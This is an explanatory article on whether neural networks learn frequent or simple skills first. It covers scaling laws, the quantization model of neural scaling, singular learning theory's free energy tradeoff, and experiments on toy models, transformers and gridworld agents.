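# Do neural networks learn common skills first or simple ones? Skill quanta, skill graphs and complexity ordering

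## What it means for a network to learn skills in an order

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training means showing the network examples and, after each batch, shifting the parameters a little in a direction that would have improved its predictions. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, spend most of their training learning to predict the next token in a stretch of text. A token is a word or a piece of one.

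Such a network learns different abilities at different times, though nobody sets the order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested copies of several language models, saved at different points in training, on 91 simple tasks. The models learned copying first, followed by simple string operations, picking facts out of a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

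Several theories disagree about whether the order in which a network learns skills depends on how often a skill is needed for the training data, how complicated the skill is for the network to represent, or which other skills it builds on. Here, a skill is an ability or piece of knowledge that lowers prediction loss on some of the data.

### Loss and how it falls

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training loss is the average of these losses over the training text. Researchers usually report the same average on text they held back from training, where memorising does not help.

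Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people do not write predictably. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) identifies this minimum loss, for a context of a given length, as the conditional entropy of the next token. This is the uncertainty that remains when the preceding tokens are known, and it depends only on the text.

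Above that floor the loss falls with surprising regularity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic scaling law as

L(x) = L∞ + K·x^(−α)

where x is model size, amount of data or computation, L∞ is the floor, and K and α are positive constants. If one plots the excess L − L∞ against x with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law of this kind is a straight line with slope −α. For language models α tends to be small. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured an exponent of 0.083 for loss against parameters in six sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models. At that rate a network with ten times the parameters has about 17 per cent less loss, and halving the loss takes roughly four thousand times the parameters. As *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out, the law for one quantity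 holds when the others are not the bottleneck, and the exponents are not necessarily universal.

We can't identify individual skills from such a curve because it averages too many things together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, therefore tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, over more than 110 training runs. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a fairly short interval, and settled on a lower plateau. These drops happened at very different times for different tokens, and together they added up to the smooth curve. When the team repeated a run from a different random start, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time, which is evidence that the order isn't simply luck.

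A second power law comes from the data. In a Zipf distribution, the r-th most common item has frequency C/r^s, where C and s are constants. For words, s is close to 1, so the second most common word is about half as common as the first. In the Brown Corpus, a standard sample of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7 per cent of all words and "of" a little over 3.5 per cent. The law is only approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 English books and found one that fits more than 40 per cent of them.

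The quantization hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues extends this idea from words to skills. It holds that knowledge comes in indivisible units (quanta) whose frequencies of use, like those of words, follow a power law. Straight lines in loss plots are weak evidence for this hypothesis. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict random walks on a random graph of 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one, which fit the results with several times less error than an exponential did.

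### When a skill counts as acquired

Learning a skill lowers the average loss by the product of two numbers. The skill's use frequency, p, is the fraction of training examples on which it helps prediction. Its gain per use, Δ, is the average drop in loss on those examples once the network has learned it. If a skill helps on one example in fifty and lowers the loss there by 0.5, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is easy to miss when the total is 2 or 3.

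A network has acquired a skill when its loss, measured only on examples that use the skill, first falls below a chosen threshold, or its accuracy on them first rises above one. Somebody has to pick those examples. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* and define a skill by the dataset and metric that measure it. They add that people can dispute which skill a given dataset measures.

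The choice of threshold also affects how closely the orders in different models agree. Liu and colleagues used two kinds. Under an absolute threshold, a model has acquired a task at the first saved checkpoint where its accuracy passes a fixed level, such as 80 per cent. Under a relative threshold, it has acquired the task when it reaches a set fraction of its own best score on that task. With absolute thresholds, the rank correlation between models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. With relative thresholds, agreement was substantially lower.

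They explain that a relative threshold can count a model as having learned a task it cannot do. A weak model whose accuracy on a translation task never exceeds 10 per cent reaches nine tenths of its best score at 9 per cent, perhaps very early in training, when it cannot translate at all. That seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer absolute thresholds. But with absolute thresholds, Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never mastered together in last place, so tasks that neither model in a pair mastered count as agreement, which probably raises the correlations somewhat.

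Wang and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and take the centre of the drop as the token's learning time, so they don't need a threshold. This works for tokens with one main drop, but less well for those that improve in several stages.

Using the "first point" is also a convention, because networks forget. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, sorted tokens by whether the model's predictions were still improving, had levelled off, or were getting worse over the rest of training. Every model had some tokens on which its predictions were getting worse. In larger models, predictions for some tokens got worse for a while and then improved again. A skill that follows this pattern has at least two points in training at which one could say the network learned it.

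### Size, data and steps

Even with an agreed threshold, "first" can refer to any of three common measures: the size of the smallest network that learns the skill, the amount of data a given network needs to learn it, or the number of training steps it takes within a single run. The last two are hard to tell apart when a network sees each piece of text only once, because every step brings fresh data. They differ when the network trains on the same text repeatedly.

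The same two skills can come in opposite orders on different axes. Take two invented ones:

- Knowing the world's capital cities helps on 1 example in 1,000 and takes 10,000 parameters to store.
- Reading Roman numerals helps on 1 example in 100,000 and takes 500 parameters, because a short rule covers all the cases.

Suppose also that a network needs to see 100 relevant examples to learn either skill. As its training data grows, a large network learns the capitals at about 100,000 examples and the numerals at about 10 million. With unlimited data, the smallest network with room for the numerals has 500 parameters, and the smallest with room for the capitals has 10,000. So the capitals come first as data increases, but the numerals come first as network size increases, even though the skills are the same.

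The reversal depends on the two skills needing different numbers of parameters. Michaud and colleagues assume for simplicity that every quantum needs the same number. Under that assumption, the more useful skill can come first on both axes.

Real skills do seem to differ in this respect. Roberts and colleagues trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters under nine fixed compute budgets. Within a fixed budget, a larger model trains on less data, so each skill has a best balance between the two. Models did best on factual questions with more parameters than the usual balance, and on code with more data. Part of the difference came from how much of each kind of text was in the training mix, but a difference remained when the team compared the two at equal shares. They suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. The results show that size and data help different skills to different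 degrees, which is necessary for two skills to trade places in the learning order, though they don't show such a trade.

Xia and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they compared OPT models, a family that Meta trained on the same body of text, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At equal perplexity (the exponential of the loss), models of very different sizes were improving on much the same tokens, and the team concluded that all sizes learn the same phenomena in the same order. For most language, then, size may affect how fast a model learns more than the order in which it learns. But sorting tokens by trend is a coarse method, and it could miss a pair of rare skills swapping places in the order.

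Order on the step axis also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes, which the other two axes mostly leave out. In a simplified model of two independent skills, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that under plain gradient descent the time to learn the rarer skill grew roughly as 1/p, where p is that skill's frequency. Under a variant that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the rarer skill came after a constant delay, however rare it was. A claim that one skill comes before another is therefore incomplete without the axis, and on the step axis it should probably include the optimiser too.

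### Three orders

The theories put forward three principles:

- **Frequency order:** a network acquires more often used skills before less often used ones.
- **Complexity order:** a network acquires less complex skills or solutions before more complex ones.
- **Order by prerequisite:** a network acquires a skill no earlier than the skills that make it possible or much cheaper to learn.

Complexity here means the local learning coefficient, λ, a measure from singular learning theory, which is a branch of Bayesian statistics that applies to neural networks. Around any solution there is a region of parameter settings with almost the same loss, and λ measures how fast the volume of that region shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. A simple solution has a small λ, meaning that many nearby settings perform nearly as well. A quantity called free energy captures the tradeoff between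 λ and loss.

Forecasting what a network will be able to do next requires choosing among these principles, because each needs a different measurement. Using frequency order means counting how often the training data uses each missing skill. Using complexity order means estimating λ for solutions the network has not yet reached, which is much harder. Using prerequisite order means testing which component skills the network already has.

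Watching a model learn ordinary text does not show whether it learns common skills or simple ones first, because common things in language also tend to be simple. Wang and colleagues found that models learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words earlier than tokens that depend on a long context. The first result fits frequency order, and the second fits complexity order if context length is a rough measure of complexity, but many of the same tokens may account for both results.

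It helps to have a case where frequency and complexity pull apart. Here are three invented skills, each with a gain per use of 1:

| Skill | Use frequency (p) | Gain per use (Δ) | Complexity (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 80 |
| B | 0.04 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 0.002 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose skill A is common and complex, skill C is rare and simple, and skill B is between them in both frequency and complexity. A network that learns the most common skills first will learn A, then B, then C, and one that learns the simplest skills first will learn them in the reverse order.

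## Complexity order: the tradeoff between loss and complexity

The exact version of the idea that networks learn simple things before complex ones is a result about solutions, not skills. A solution is a setting of all the network's parameters at which no small change lowers the loss. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian learner trades a solution's loss against its local learning coefficient, λ, which measures its complexity. As the learner gets more data, it moves from simple solutions that predict poorly to complex ones that predict well. The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary training does the same.

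### Complexity as shrinking volume

Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most a small amount ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

Two tiny networks with two parameters each, w₁ and w₂, show how the exponent λ depends on the shape of the loss near a minimum. In the first, the loss near the solution exceeds its minimum by w₁² + w₂². The settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. This minimum is non-degenerate because moving in any direction raises the loss. In the second network, the excess is w₁², and the minimum is degenerate because changing w₂ has no effect. The settings within ε of the minimum form a strip of width 2√ε, whose area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of 100 and the strip's by a factor of 10.

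Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the pattern for simple sums like these in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Each parameter that raises the loss quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, one that raises it as a fourth power adds 1/4, and an unused one adds nothing. So λ is a little like half the number of parameters the solution depends on. It doesn't measure steepness, so 100w₁² + 100w₂² has λ = 1, the same as w₁² + w₂².

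Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Researchers estimate it by starting from the trained parameters, taking many small noisy steps while a penalty keeps them close to the start, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. If many nearby parameter values are nearly as good, the loss rises little and the estimate is low. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, but Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator throughout training, when a network usually isn't at one. The estimate also depends on the step size and penalty strength, so comparing estimates made with the same settings is safer than relying on a single value.

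### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of parameters. It starts with a prior, a probability for every possible setting, and after seeing n data points it multiplies each probability by exp(−n × loss) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This new distribution is the posterior. How much of it lies near a given solution, with loss L and complexity λ, follows in three steps:

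1. Every setting near the solution has a loss of at least L, so the whole region carries a factor of e^(−nL).
2. Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n get almost no weight. What counts is the volume of settings within about 1/n of the minimum, which is roughly (1/n)^λ.
3. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

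The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. Watanabe's full formula also has terms that grow more slowly or not at all, including one for the region's prior probability.

Now compare a simple solution, with loss L₁ and complexity λ₁, with one that is more accurate and more complex, with loss L₂ and complexity λ₂. Write ΔL = L₁ − L₂ and Δλ = λ₂ − λ₁, both positive. Subtracting the free energies gives

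F₁ − F₂ ≈ nΔL − Δλ log n

The complex solution takes over when this is positive, which means when

n / log n > Δλ / ΔL

For n above about 3, n / log n grows with n, so the posterior switches only once, at a critical sample size. If Δλ = 10 and ΔL = 0.1, the ratio Δλ/ΔL is 100 and the switch comes at about 650 data points. Either doubling the complexity gap or halving the loss gap moves it to about 1,460.

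The loss difference thus has as much say as the complexity difference, and the posterior need not work through solutions from simplest to most complex. Here are three invented ones:

| Solution | Loss (L) | Complexity (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 5 |
| Q | 0.99 | 10 |
| R | 0.50 | 20 |

R overtakes P at about 150 data points, whereas Q would need more than 4,000 to do so. The posterior therefore moves directly from the simplest solution, P, to the most complex, R, without ever concentrating on Q.

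A weaker complexity order still holds. As the amount of data grows, each solution the posterior moves to is more complex than the last, at least as far as the loss and complexity terms determine the move. The new solution must have lower loss, because more data gives the loss term more weight relative to the complexity term. It must also have higher λ, because otherwise the posterior would have concentrated on it from the start. Ordering individual skills this way requires treating each skill as its own transition, with a loss reduction and a complexity that don't depend on what else the network has learned.

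When two solutions have equal loss, only λ determines which is more likely, as Wang and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning*. The odds in favour of the simpler one are about n^Δλ, where n is the number of data points. With 1,000 data points and a difference of 1 in λ, the odds are about 1,000 to 1.

### Polygons in a toy model

The claim that trained networks follow this pattern goes back to Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network has 18 parameters. It receives six inputs, one active at a time, compresses them into two hidden units and is trained to reproduce them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the important solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

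The network is small enough for Chen and colleagues to calculate λ exactly for both the pentagon and the hexagon. The pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it pins down three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2. The ratio Δλ/ΔL is about 73, which gives a critical sample size of about 445. Including the contribution of the prior, which favours the pentagon's shorter arrows, raises this to 601. When the team sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets for each value of n, the switch from pentagon to hexagon came between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula describes Bayesian learning, though the match depends on including the prior's contribution, which is one of the smaller terms.

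They then trained the same network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. They started it near a four-sided solution so that it would pass through several high-loss solutions. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons, and the estimated λ jumped each time the loss dropped to a lower plateau. The formula also implies that each successive transition should cut the loss by less per unit of added λ, and the transitions they observed fit this too.

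But SGD never switched from the pentagon to the hexagon in these runs, which used 1,000 training examples. At that size, Chen and colleagues' own values imply odds of roughly 1,700 to 1 in favor of the hexagon. The posterior can shift its weight between distant regions, but gradient descent has to move through the space between them, perhaps across a barrier of high loss. Chen and colleagues allow that SGD may make the switch with a low probability per step.

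For that reason, their proposal, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, is one-directional. It holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size, but not that training makes every move the posterior does. In the toy model, most observed training transitions appear to have a counterpart in the posterior. The analysis was inconclusive for two transitions between highly degenerate four-sided solutions, because the predicted posterior transition occurred at such a small sample size that small errors in λ or in the prior's contribution could remove it.

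### Stages in transformers

Hoogland and colleagues looked for the same link in two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression from examples in its context. It saw input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. They estimated λ at checkpoints throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever the λ curve levelled off. Because they used λ to set the boundaries, they tested whether anything recognisable happened within the stages.

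Both models had five stages, and every stage except the last showed a notable change. In its first 900 steps, the language model learned which tokens tend to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Over the next two stages, which ended at step 17,000, it built an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The regression model first learned the best guess that ignores the context, and then learned to use the context.

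This sequence goes from simple to complex in the everyday sense, but the estimated λ did not always rise along with it. It fell during the language model's third stage (steps 6,500 to 8,500), while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. In the regression model it fell for two stages, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while predictions on typical sequences kept improving. Over the same period the model got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many of the weights in its normalisation layers also went to zero, so the output no longer depended on a large share of the parameters. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall in λ.

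A stage in which loss and λ both fall doesn't fit the tradeoff. The later solution then has lower free energy at every sample size, so a Bayesian learner would have had no reason to favour the earlier one. The smaller terms of the formula might explain such a stage, or gradient descent may have taken a long time to find the better solution. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem.

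A related experiment gives the tradeoff more support, because the researchers could vary the loss and complexity of the competing solutions. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) drew the hidden rule for each sequence from a fixed list of M rules. A transformer can do well by using a general method that works for any linear rule, or by memorising the list, which gives lower loss on the training distribution. As M grows, the loss advantage of memorising shrinks and the complexity of memorising should grow. Both changes raise Δλ/ΔL, so memorising should replace the general method later in training.

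With very short lists, the transformers went directly to the memorising solution. With M between 16 and 128, they first approached the general solution and then left it, so their error on new rules fell and later rose. With M of 362 or more, they stayed with the general solution until training ended. The estimated λ of the memorising solution rose with M and, as predicted, passed that of the general solution at about the value of M where the transformers began to approach the general solution first. Above M = 32 it unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because the transformers were only approximating the ideal memorising solution.

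### Reinforcement learning: regret instead of loss

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions rather than from correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the free energy formula for this setting. Regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own, replaces loss, and n is the number of episodes. The proof covers environments in which no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds, for example, when actions have no random effects and the network can represent an optimal policy.

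They tested it on an agent that moves around an 11 × 11 grid looking for cheese and earns more for getting there sooner. In a share α of the episodes the cheese is in a random square, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. With α = 0.6 the agents typically went through three policies:

| Policy | Mean estimated λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Move up and left, through the cheese where possible | 126 | 47 |
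| Go directly to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

The figures come from 25 runs with different random starts. At each change of policy, regret dropped sharply and the estimated λ rose sharply. The estimator is built from changes in regret, so Elliott and colleagues checked whether λ was only regret in another form. They tested for a linear relationship between the two across the three policies and rejected it (p ≈ 0.0001). Within the final policy, λ drifted down in every run although behaviour hardly changed. This fits the formula, since at equal regret a simpler way of representing the same policy has lower free energy.

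The share α determines how much the second and third policies differ in regret. When the cheese is in the corner, both are optimal. They differ only in random-placement episodes, and only when reaching the cheese takes a move down or to the right, which the second policy never makes. If g is the average regret of the second policy in random-placement episodes, its regret over all episodes is αg, and that of the third is zero. The critical sample size n* for the switch between them is then given by

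n* / log n* = Δλ / (αg)

Halving α doubles the right-hand side, so the simpler policy remains favored until the sample size is more than twice as large. At α = 0 the two policies perform equally well in training, and the simpler one is favored at any sample size. Earlier work on a similar environment found that agents trained this way learn to head for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. α acts roughly as the use frequency of the ability to find cheese anywhere, and it enters the formula through the loss term.

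The timing of the transitions agrees less well. Elliott and colleagues expected a larger α to push agents out of the first policy too. But among the runs that reached the second policy, those with a larger α tended to reach it later. Their linear fit puts the delay at about 200 training steps between α = 0.4 and α = 0.7. At high α, some agents also went directly from the first policy to the third, particularly when they gave more weight to distant rewards. Skipping is compatible with the formula, as solution Q showed, but the delay suggests that something other than free energy determines the timing.

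### From the posterior to gradient descent

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but nobody trains large networks by computing one. Most results in singular learning theory concern that idealised case, and *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) points out that the parameters SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones. In practice, researchers use the posterior as a model of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes how they treat the optimiser's path as an idealised Bayesian learning process, derive predictions from the theory, and test them on real networks. This approach is reasonable, but each success supports only the prediction tested.

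In the posterior, n is the number of data points. In the toy model, SGD went over the same 1,000 examples thousands of times, so n never changed, and the formula doesn't explain why the solutions changed during training. Elliott and colleagues avoid this problem by using the number of episodes the agent has experienced so far as n, which makes sense when the data are always fresh. When the data are repeated, treating training time as n is only an analogy.

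The formula is also exact only in the limit of large n, whereas every transition happens at finite n. In the toy model the prior alone moved the critical sample size by about a third, and Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior can delay a transition or remove it. The formula is least accurate at the start of training, where n is small and the ignored terms are relatively large, and this is the period that matters most for a theory about what networks learn first. The derivation also assumes that the loss is an analytic function, meaning that a power series can describe it around every point. In the toy model this assumption fails at the four-sided solutions, where most of the observed SGD transitions began.

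The most important assumption for trained networks is that gradient descent behaves like the posterior. A standard argument for this starts with the noise in SGD, which comes from estimating each step from a small batch. A random process that keeps drifting downhill spends more time in large low-loss regions than in small ones. If the noise has about the same strength in all directions, the long-run distribution has the same form as a posterior. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* treats that as a special case. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists further conditions, including batches much smaller than the dataset and noise that changes slowly from one parameter setting to the next. Training on all the data at once removes the noise, so this argument no longer applies.

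Earlier proofs of the correspondence also assumed non-degenerate minima, which rules out the degeneracy that λ measures. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) drop that assumption in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late phase of SGD as diffusion through a porous material with some hard-to-reach places, and find that SGD settles into a modified posterior that gives extra weight to the accessible regions. Their result applies within a region where λ is roughly constant, as it tends to be between transitions but not during them. It therefore supports the comparison for the plateaus but does not settle the order of the jumps.

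The experiments disagree with the Bayesian picture on a similar point. Under the formula, a more accurate solution is always favored in the end, however complex it is. But when the list of rules was long, the transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained never moved away from the general method. The team could not tell whether the models lacked capacity, needed more training or had lost the ability to change, or whether gradient descent selects solutions differently from the posterior.

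Larsson (2026), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives the most direct theoretical support for a pull towards low λ. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added random noise of equal strength in every direction. The loss x⁴y², for example, is zero on the line x = 0, where λ = 1/4, and on the line y = 0, where λ = 1/2 except at the crossing. A process that starts on the line y = 0 moves randomly along it, with a drift towards the crossing that grows without limit as it gets closer. Once it reaches the crossing, it moves onto the line x = 0 and stays on it. Larsson derives similar behaviour for any analytic loss, with the process moving to ever lower λ as far as it can without leaving zero loss.

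The analysis assumes a fixed dataset and noise that is equal in all directions, and Larsson has not yet proved that the process converges to the limit he describes. It also concerns movement among solutions of equal loss, so it can explain why λ would fall while the loss stays constant, as happened late in the gridworld runs, but not why λ would rise as the loss falls, as complexity order predicts.

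## Frequency order: the quantization model of neural scaling

The free energy formula compares whole solutions, whereas the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues orders individual skills. It assumes each skill's effect on the loss is fixed, and derives the order in which networks learn skills and the power laws that researchers see in loss curves. In the model's usual form, every skill takes the same resources to learn, so only frequency, not complexity, can determine the order.

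### The hypothesis

The model rests on three conjectures, which together make up the quantization hypothesis:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, the quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order, the Q Sequence. Optimally trained networks should learn them in that order, so a larger network or a longer run simply gets further down the same list.
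3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They also treat the quanta as independent, though they suggest that a hierarchy might be more realistic. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several later accounts that explain the order of learning partly by dependencies between skills.

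### From frequencies to power laws

Number the quanta by how often the data uses them, with k = 1 for the most common. The third conjecture then gives the use frequency of the k-th quantum as

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k. Dividing by this sum makes the frequencies add up to 1, because the model assumes that each example depends on a single quantum. Suppose also that the loss on an example is b before the network learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every quantum. The gain per use is then Δ = b − a. The loss of a network that has learned the n most common quanta follows in three steps:

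1. Examples that use one of those n quanta have loss a, and all others have loss b. The average loss is therefore a plus Δ times the sum of p_k over all k above n.
2. For large n, the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k above n is close to the integral of the same function, which is n^(−α)/α.
3. The loss is therefore

L_n ≈ a + [Δ / (α ζ(α+1))] × n^(−α)

So the excess loss above the floor a falls as a power law in the number of quanta learned. With α = 0.4, doubling that number removes about 24 per cent of the excess.

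Nobody can count quanta directly, so Michaud and colleagues need a further assumption for each quantity that a researcher can vary.

For scaling with parameters, the quantization model assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and its excess loss is proportional to N^(−α).

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network trained on a fixed dataset for many passes learns a quantum if at least τ examples use it. Among D examples, about D × p_k use the k-th quantum. The last quantum the network can learn, the n-th, satisfies D × p_n = τ, so n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). The excess loss is then proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

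For training steps on fresh data, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p. After S steps the network has learned a number of quanta proportional to S^(1/(α+1)), which gives the same exponent as for data, α/(α+1).

The exponent for data is smaller than the one for parameters because each further quantum is rarer than the last, so it needs more data to reach the threshold but the same number of parameters. The invented skills A, B and C from the first section have use frequencies of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.002. With a threshold of 100 examples, a network learns A at 1,000 training examples, B at 2,500 and C at 50,000. Their complexities of 80, 10 and 2 do not affect when the network learns them.

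*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) adds an exponent for computation, defined as N × S. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when training lasts just long enough to learn the last quantum that fits in the network, so S should grow as N^(α+1). Computation then grows as N^(α+2), and the excess loss falls as computation to the power −α/(α+2).

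In the original model, parameters and data limit the number of quanta separately, and whichever runs out first sets the loss. Michaud and colleagues note that this is too simple, because larger networks also learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same framework to derive a law in which parameters and data jointly control the number of skills learned, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. Repeating the text doesn't help with rare skills, since it supplies no new examples of them.

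### When usefulness and frequency differ

The quantization model's second conjecture orders quanta by usefulness, although people often summarise the model as "common skills first". Liu and colleagues, who tested models on 91 simple tasks, accurately describe the order as one that reduces total loss as efficiently as possible. A quantum's usefulness is pΔ, where p is how often it is used and Δ is how much it lowers the loss each time. If one quantum helps on 1 example in 100 and lowers the loss there by 0.1, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.001. Another that helps on 1 example in 500 but lowers the loss there by 1 reduces the average loss by 0.002. The rarer quantum is twice as useful, so it belongs earlier in the Q Sequence.

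Frequency order therefore follows from usefulness only if all quanta have the same gain, or if the gains don't vary enough to reverse the order. The quanta must also take up the same amount of capacity. If some take up far more than others, a small network may do better with several small quanta than with one large quantum that is more useful than any one of them.

Michaud and colleagues also tried other assumptions about gain. In one, the network initially predicts each token at its overall frequency, so the loss on examples that use a quantum is −log p before the network learns it and 0 afterwards. Rarer quanta then have larger gains. But frequency times gain, −p log p, still decreases as p decreases, provided p is below about 0.37, so the order stays almost exactly the same. The excess loss is also still close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction. The result can therefore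 hold when gains are unequal, though gain here depends on frequency in a very regular way, which may not be true of real skills.

Unequal gains also affect the three derivations differently. In the data derivation, the network learns a quantum when D reaches τ/p, regardless of the quantum's gain Δ. In the parameter derivation, an optimally trained network gives its limited capacity to the quanta with the largest pΔ, the amount by which a quantum lowers the average loss. For training steps, Michaud and colleagues argue that the gradient for a quantum may also be proportional to pΔ. So if gains differ, the same quanta can be learned in one order as data grows and in another as the network grows, even if every quantum needs the same capacity and the same number of examples.

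### How strictly order follows frequency

The data derivation has a simpler precursor. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that is just a lookup table. Each example has a single feature, such as a word, and the feature determines the correct label. The learner stores every pair it sees and makes an error only on a feature it has never seen. If feature i has probability θ_i, the chance that it is missing from n examples and then turns up in the next one is θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n. The expected error is the sum of this over all features:

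E_n = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

Features with θ_i much larger than 1/n are almost certainly in the table, and those with θ_i much smaller than 1/n rarely appear. Most of the error comes from features in between. When the probabilities follow a power law with exponent α + 1, the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)), the same exponent that Michaud and colleagues later derived for data scaling.

This only works if the frequencies have a long tail. If m features are equally common, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, much faster than the loss of real networks. Hutter also tried the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book, and a power law fitted the error reasonably well.

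*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that researchers studying human activity had independently reached the same formula from data on debugging, assembly and repair work. This suggests that the exponent comes from how long it takes to encounter rare things and has little to do with neural networks in particular. A matching exponent is therefore not strong evidence about how networks learn.

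Hutter's learner corresponds to a threshold of τ = 1, meaning it needs only one example of a skill, so its order of learning is only loosely tied to frequency. If one skill is twice as common as another, and examples come in random order and never use both, the rarer skill is learned first a third of the time. With a threshold of 10 examples, this happens only about 6 per cent of the time, and with a threshold of 100, less than once in a million. The relative spread in the number of examples it takes to reach the threshold is about 1/√τ, so chance affects the order less when the threshold is high. Michaud and colleagues similarly note that the loss curve varies less from run to run when τ is large.

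Even with a high threshold, skills with nearly equal frequencies can be learned in either order. When α = 0.4, the 100th and 101st quanta differ in frequency by 1.4 per cent. With a threshold of 800, the rarer one would still be learned first by chance about 40 per cent of the time. The model therefore predicts that very common skills are reliably learned before very rare ones, but that skills with similar frequencies are often learned out of order.

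### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial dataset built to have the structure the model assumes. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500, the control bits, is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. The other 100 are random task bits. Each subtask has its own randomly chosen set of three task bits, and the correct answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

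Parity suits the purpose because knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer. Until a network finds all three, it can only guess, and its loss on the subtask is 1 bit. Once it solves the subtask, that loss falls close to 0. Each subtask therefore behaves much like a quantum with a gain of 1 bit.

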